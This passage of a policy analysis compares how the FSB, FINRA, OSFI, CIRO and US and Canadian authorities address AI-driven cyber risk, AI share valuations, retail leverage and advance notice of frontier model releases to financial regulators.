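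The AI Security Institute could run a more controlled test. It said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and staff or systems that respond to attacks in real time. The case for defence would be much stronger if models that broke into Zero Energy every time usually failed against a network with AI-assisted defenders.

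## How do the three bodies' concerns compare?

The FSB, FINRA and OSFI all warned about AI-assisted cyber attacks and about financial firms' dependence on the same suppliers. Only the FSB treated high prices for AI shares as a danger in themselves, and only its chair asked governments to manage the release of AI models.

The table compares Bailey's August letter, FINRA's annual oversight report and OSFI's two AI bulletins, and names any other document an entry relies on. "Stated" means the body described the subject as a risk or gave advice on it. "Touched on" means it mentioned the subject briefly or for another purpose.

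| | FSB | FINRA | OSFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 August 2026, published 31 August | 9 December 2025 | April and 13 July 2026 |
| Audience | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors | Member firms | Federally regulated financial institutions |
| Legal force | None | No new duties, but existing rules bind | No new duties, but supervisors apply the underlying guidelines |
| Valuations | Stated | Absent | Touched on, in the April outlook |
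| Retail leverage | Stated | Touched on, as a matter of disclosure | Absent |
| Cyber attack | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Shared suppliers | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Firms' own use of AI | Stated, in the October sound practices | Stated | Stated |
| Who is asked to act | Governments, financial authorities and firms | Member firms | Institutions |

### Cyber attacks and shared suppliers

The three "stated" entries for cyber attacks cover different kinds of harm. FINRA wrote mostly about crimes against one firm or customer, such as opening an account with a forged driving licence. Bailey and OSFI also worried that attackers could reach many institutions at once.

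OSFI's concerns are closer to the FSB's than FINRA's are. Like Bailey, OSFI warned about simultaneous attacks, overstretched suppliers and outages from hurried patching. This overlap is unsurprising, since OSFI, unlike FINRA, has a seat on the FSB. OSFI's April bulletin ends with a list of international work, including the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos and an October 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity from a G7 group of cyber experts.

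Officials in different countries share information and read the same test results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had investigated separately. If those tests overstated the danger to a real bank, several regulators could make the same mistake. The thefts that the FBI linked to ARTEX are better confirmation because they happened outside a laboratory.

The bodies differ more over who should act. Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that can break into software used by 40 banks. Bailey wanted governments to have a procedure in place before the release. OSFI's advice would help the banks after the release by getting them to patch faster and limit how far an intruder can go. FINRA's advice would help a broker notice a suspicious login or a forged document.

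OSFI called for the public and private sectors to share information and prepare together, but it did not ask anyone to control the models.

### How far mandates explain the differences

FINRA describes its mission as protecting investors and promoting market integrity, which is why it wrote about customer communications, recordkeeping and the supervision of AI agents. An examiner can ask whether a broker explained the risks of a technology fund, but it is not the examiner's job to tell the broker that chip shares are too expensive.

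FINRA (2025) chose the topics of interest to the largest number of firms, so the absence of a topic doesn't show that FINRA thinks it unimportant. The report's chapters cover manipulative trading, brokers' capital and brokers' ability to raise cash, among other topics, but not the general level of share prices.

FINRA's mandate doesn't explain as well why it wrote so little about leverage. FINRA writes margin rules and publishes the monthly figures on margin debt, so its staff almost certainly noticed that the debt had grown by about a third in the year to August 2025. Yet the oversight report mentions margin only as one of the risks that some mobile apps had failed to explain clearly. A compliance report is an odd place to warn about the whole market, but FINRA could have done so elsewhere.

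OSFI's mandate does not fully explain its brief treatment of AI investment either, because its main concern is the soundness of banks, and a crash in AI shares could hurt banks that have lent to AI companies. The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to businesses involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

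That total includes large technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities, many of which could repay their loans even if AI shares fell by half. It therefore measures how much business the banks do with the industry rather than what they could lose. Canadian banks may have much less at stake in data centres than in mortgages, which OSFI put at the top of its list of risks.

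Bailey's request about model release, by contrast, said more than the FSB's mandate would suggest, because the FSB coordinates financial authorities and AI developers are not financial firms. He still had a reason to raise the subject, since the mandate covers weaknesses in the financial system wherever they come from.

### How far timing explains them

FINRA released its report four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it had less reason than Bailey or OSFI to think that the time available for patching was about to shrink.

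CIRO, FINRA's Canadian counterpart, is a rough test of how much this matters, because it wrote its frontier AI alert after Mythos. If FINRA and OSFI differed only because of their mandates, CIRO's alert should look like FINRA's report.

CIRO's discussion of cyber risk looks much more like OSFI's April bulletin. It covers Mythos and Daybreak, an OpenAI project that uses AI to help organisations find and repair software flaws. CIRO advises dealers to reassess flaws rated medium or low, because an AI system may be able to combine several into a serious attack. It also suggests measuring how long each flaw goes unrepaired.

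CIRO is concerned about dealers' suppliers as well as the dealers themselves. It warns of "cascading operational impacts" if AI exposes weaknesses at critical providers, and asks dealers to consider the risk of relying on a small number of them. It also recommends that dealers rehearse for simultaneous attacks on several systems.

CIRO's alert shows that a regulator of brokers can write about frontier AI in much the same way as a bank supervisor, so timing probably explains a good part of the gap between FINRA's report and OSFI's bulletins. The comparison is limited because CIRO works in Canada and its staff may have followed the lead of OSFI and the Canadian cyber centre. CIRO also left out valuations and leverage, which a cybersecurity alert wouldn't normally cover.

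Timing cannot explain everything FINRA left out. By late November 2026, more than seven months after Mythos was announced, FINRA had not issued an alert like CIRO's. Concern about AI and share prices is also older than Mythos. In the Federal Reserve's autumn 2025 survey of people who work in markets, 30% named AI as a risk to financial stability and 30% named a fall in asset prices. The results came out a month before FINRA's report.

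FINRA's next oversight report will be better evidence of why these topics were left out. If it discusses frontier AI but again says little about the growth of margin debt, FINRA likely omitted frontier AI because of timing and margin debt because of how it views its own role.

### Who speaks for the whole system in the United States?

The Federal Reserve has more responsibility for financial stability than any other US body. It lists promoting financial stability as one of its five functions, which includes trying to "minimize and contain systemic risks" through monitoring and engagement at home and abroad (Federal Reserve). It also supervises individual banks and monitors their effect on the rest of the system. FINRA's silence on AI and markets therefore does not mean that other US authorities were silent too.

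The Fed's November 2026 stability report covers most of the financial risks in Bailey's letter and explains how they could spread to the wider economy. AI investment had been an important source of US growth that year. According to 信報, if profits fell unexpectedly, share prices could drop, lenders could tighten credit and companies could cut investment. For example, a data-centre developer that could no longer borrow would stop building, and its electricians would lose work even if they owned no shares.

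樊 reports that public debt connected with advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion in October, but that private loans made the total harder to measure. The Fed can therefore tell that lenders are exposed, but not exactly how much they are owed.

The share of market professionals who named AI as a risk in the Fed's surveys rose from 9% in spring 2025 to 87% in autumn 2026.

The autumn 2025 survey covered only 23 market contacts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, so that season's 30% was seven people. If the latest survey was about the same size, 87% was about 20 people. That increase is too large to dismiss as chance, but it reflects the worries of a small group and doesn't measure how likely a crisis is.

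Respondents thought that cyber attacks and unsustainable government debt could have the most severe consequences, according to 樊. Bailey had emphasised both in August.

Fed officials have also spoken about AI individually. Three days after the November report, Governor Michael Barr (2026) said in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* that it was his fourth speech in a year solely about AI. Such speeches show what policymakers are thinking about but do not commit the Fed. In another speech on AI's benefits and risks, a Fed governor noted that the views were personal and not necessarily those of colleagues.

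#### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a group of US regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis to watch for threats to the whole financial system. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the Fed and the SEC but not FINRA.

The Council has held a series of roundtables on AI for regulators and companies. One, on 1 May 2026, dealt with cybersecurity and risk management, which OSFI had covered in its April bulletin. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said there that AI tools were evolving rapidly much earlier than many people had expected, and that this had made their risks and benefits more tangible (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*).

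A roundtable can spread information quickly, but it imposes no obligations. The Council's strongest power over companies is to put a large non-bank financial company under the Fed's supervision. That power would not normally apply to an AI developer, because selling access to a model is not a financial business, even when the customers are banks.

#### The SEC

The SEC addresses some of the matters that fall between the Fed and FINRA. It published its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027 on 23 October 2026. Its examiners will look at how firms defend against cyber attacks powered by "super intelligence", according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

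The SEC was using the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", but it can mislead readers who know it as the name for a machine far more capable than any human. The Fed also used it in its November report, and the Chinese news service Yicai describes it as President Trump's preferred name for AI. Someone who searched the SEC's priorities only for "artificial intelligence" might wrongly conclude that the agency had lost interest in the subject.

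The SEC also comes closer than FINRA's report to Bailey's concern about retail leverage. Its examiners will pay extra attention when investment advisers recommend inverse ETFs or single-stock ETFs, which track one company's shares and often use leverage. They will also check brokers' recommendations of single-stock ETFs. Both checks cover whether the product suited the customer, not how much selling these funds might collectively cause in a falling market.

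The SEC will continue to inspect FINRA's main programmes and some of its examinations of brokers, so it can press FINRA to pay more attention to a risk. But the published priorities do not suggest that it plans to do this for AI and leverage.

### Who speaks for the whole system in Canada?

In Canada, the Bank of Canada assesses the whole financial system and OSFI supervises banks, whereas in the United States the Fed does both.

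The Bank of Canada warned about stretched valuations in its 2026 assessment of financial markets. That warning was much closer to Bailey's concern than anything in OSFI's bulletins. The Bank also leads the group that met about Mythos in April.

Canada's central bank warned about high share prices, as the Fed did in the United States. A reader who looked only at OSFI and FINRA would miss both warnings. The August 2026 InvestmentNews article compared an international body that watches the whole financial system with a bank supervisor and a broker regulator. Some of the differences it blurred would have appeared in almost any comparison of such bodies, whatever the subject.

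CIRO, which oversees investment dealers, ties its advice to protecting investors, market integrity and confidence in Canada's capital markets. FINRA gives much the same purpose for its own work.

### Do the separate roles cover the risk between them?

These bodies can handle much of the response to a cyber attack. Suppose attackers disable a cloud company that serves banks and brokers in both the United States and Canada. FINRA can warn the brokers it knows are customers of the company. OSFI and CIRO can press Canadian firms to have working backups, and the central banks can lend to sound banks that run short of cash. Each body knows its own firms best, and none needs to do the others' work.

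Specialisation also prevents some bad advice. FINRA has little expertise in judging whether AI companies will earn enough to justify their share prices, and brokers might treat its opinion as a recommendation to sell. The Fed and the Bank of Canada have economists who study such questions.

The arrangement works less well when a risk falls under several regulators. A large Canadian bank answers to OSFI, while its investment dealer may answer to CIRO and its US brokerage to FINRA. All three businesses could use the same AI model, but each regulator would see its use in only one of them. The FSB is the natural body to combine what the regulators see, if its members can solve the data problems it found in 2025.

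#### Retail leverage

A bigger gap concerns small investors who use leverage to bet on AI shares. Bailey was worried about the combination of leverage, high prices and a concentrated market. "The issue is not simply that investors are borrowing more," he wrote, as quoted by Roland.

Each US body sees part of that combination. Suppose someone uses a phone app to put $5,000 of savings into a fund that aims for twice the daily return of one chip company's stock. The investor borrowed nothing, so the purchase does not appear in FINRA's margin figures. Nobody recommended the fund, so Regulation Best Interest does not apply. FINRA can still check whether the app described the risks fairly, and the SEC regulates the fund itself.

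Even if all of those checks went well, the market could still have a problem. If 200,000 people made the same purchase, a sharp fall in the chip company's shares would force the fund to sell heavily, even though the broker, the fund and the investors had all followed the rules.

The Fed is best placed to add up such positions, but in its November report it stressed hedge funds' leverage, judging by 樊's and 信報's accounts. This was a reasonable priority because hedge funds borrow far more than small investors, but it meant that Bailey's concern about retail investors had little visible follow-up from the US bodies with the data or the power to act on it.

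A regular official estimate of how much leveraged funds would have to sell after a 5% or 10% fall would show whether the gap is dangerous. This would take little work, because fund companies already publish their assets and targets. Still, leveraged funds are small compared with the whole ETF market, and a regulator could reasonably decide to focus elsewhere.

#### Model release

The gap over model release is harder to close. Bailey asked for protocols, but the G20's finance ministers did not take up the request, and the other financial bodies addressed only the firms they oversee. OSFI, CIRO and the SEC can make an institution better prepared for a dangerous model, but they cannot delay its release.

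Defenders of the present arrangement could reply that financial regulators should not do this job. They could argue that a model that can break into a bank can also break into a hospital or a power station, so a government should consider all of them when deciding about its release. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic discoveries to the US government before telling the public, which shows that developers can cooperate with officials even when no financial rule requires it.

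That reply is right about who should make the decision, but it doesn't meet Bailey's request. Voluntary reports by two American companies to their own government do little to protect a bank in a country that hasn't been informed, and another developer might not report at all.

Financial authorities could reasonably seek only advance notice. In April, US and Canadian officials met bank executives about Mythos only after Anthropic had announced it. A confidential warning a few weeks earlier would have given banks and their suppliers time to replace old software and test their backups. The FSB's members could ask developers for such notice without claiming the power to approve models, but they would have to agree on who receives it and how to keep it from leaking to attackers.
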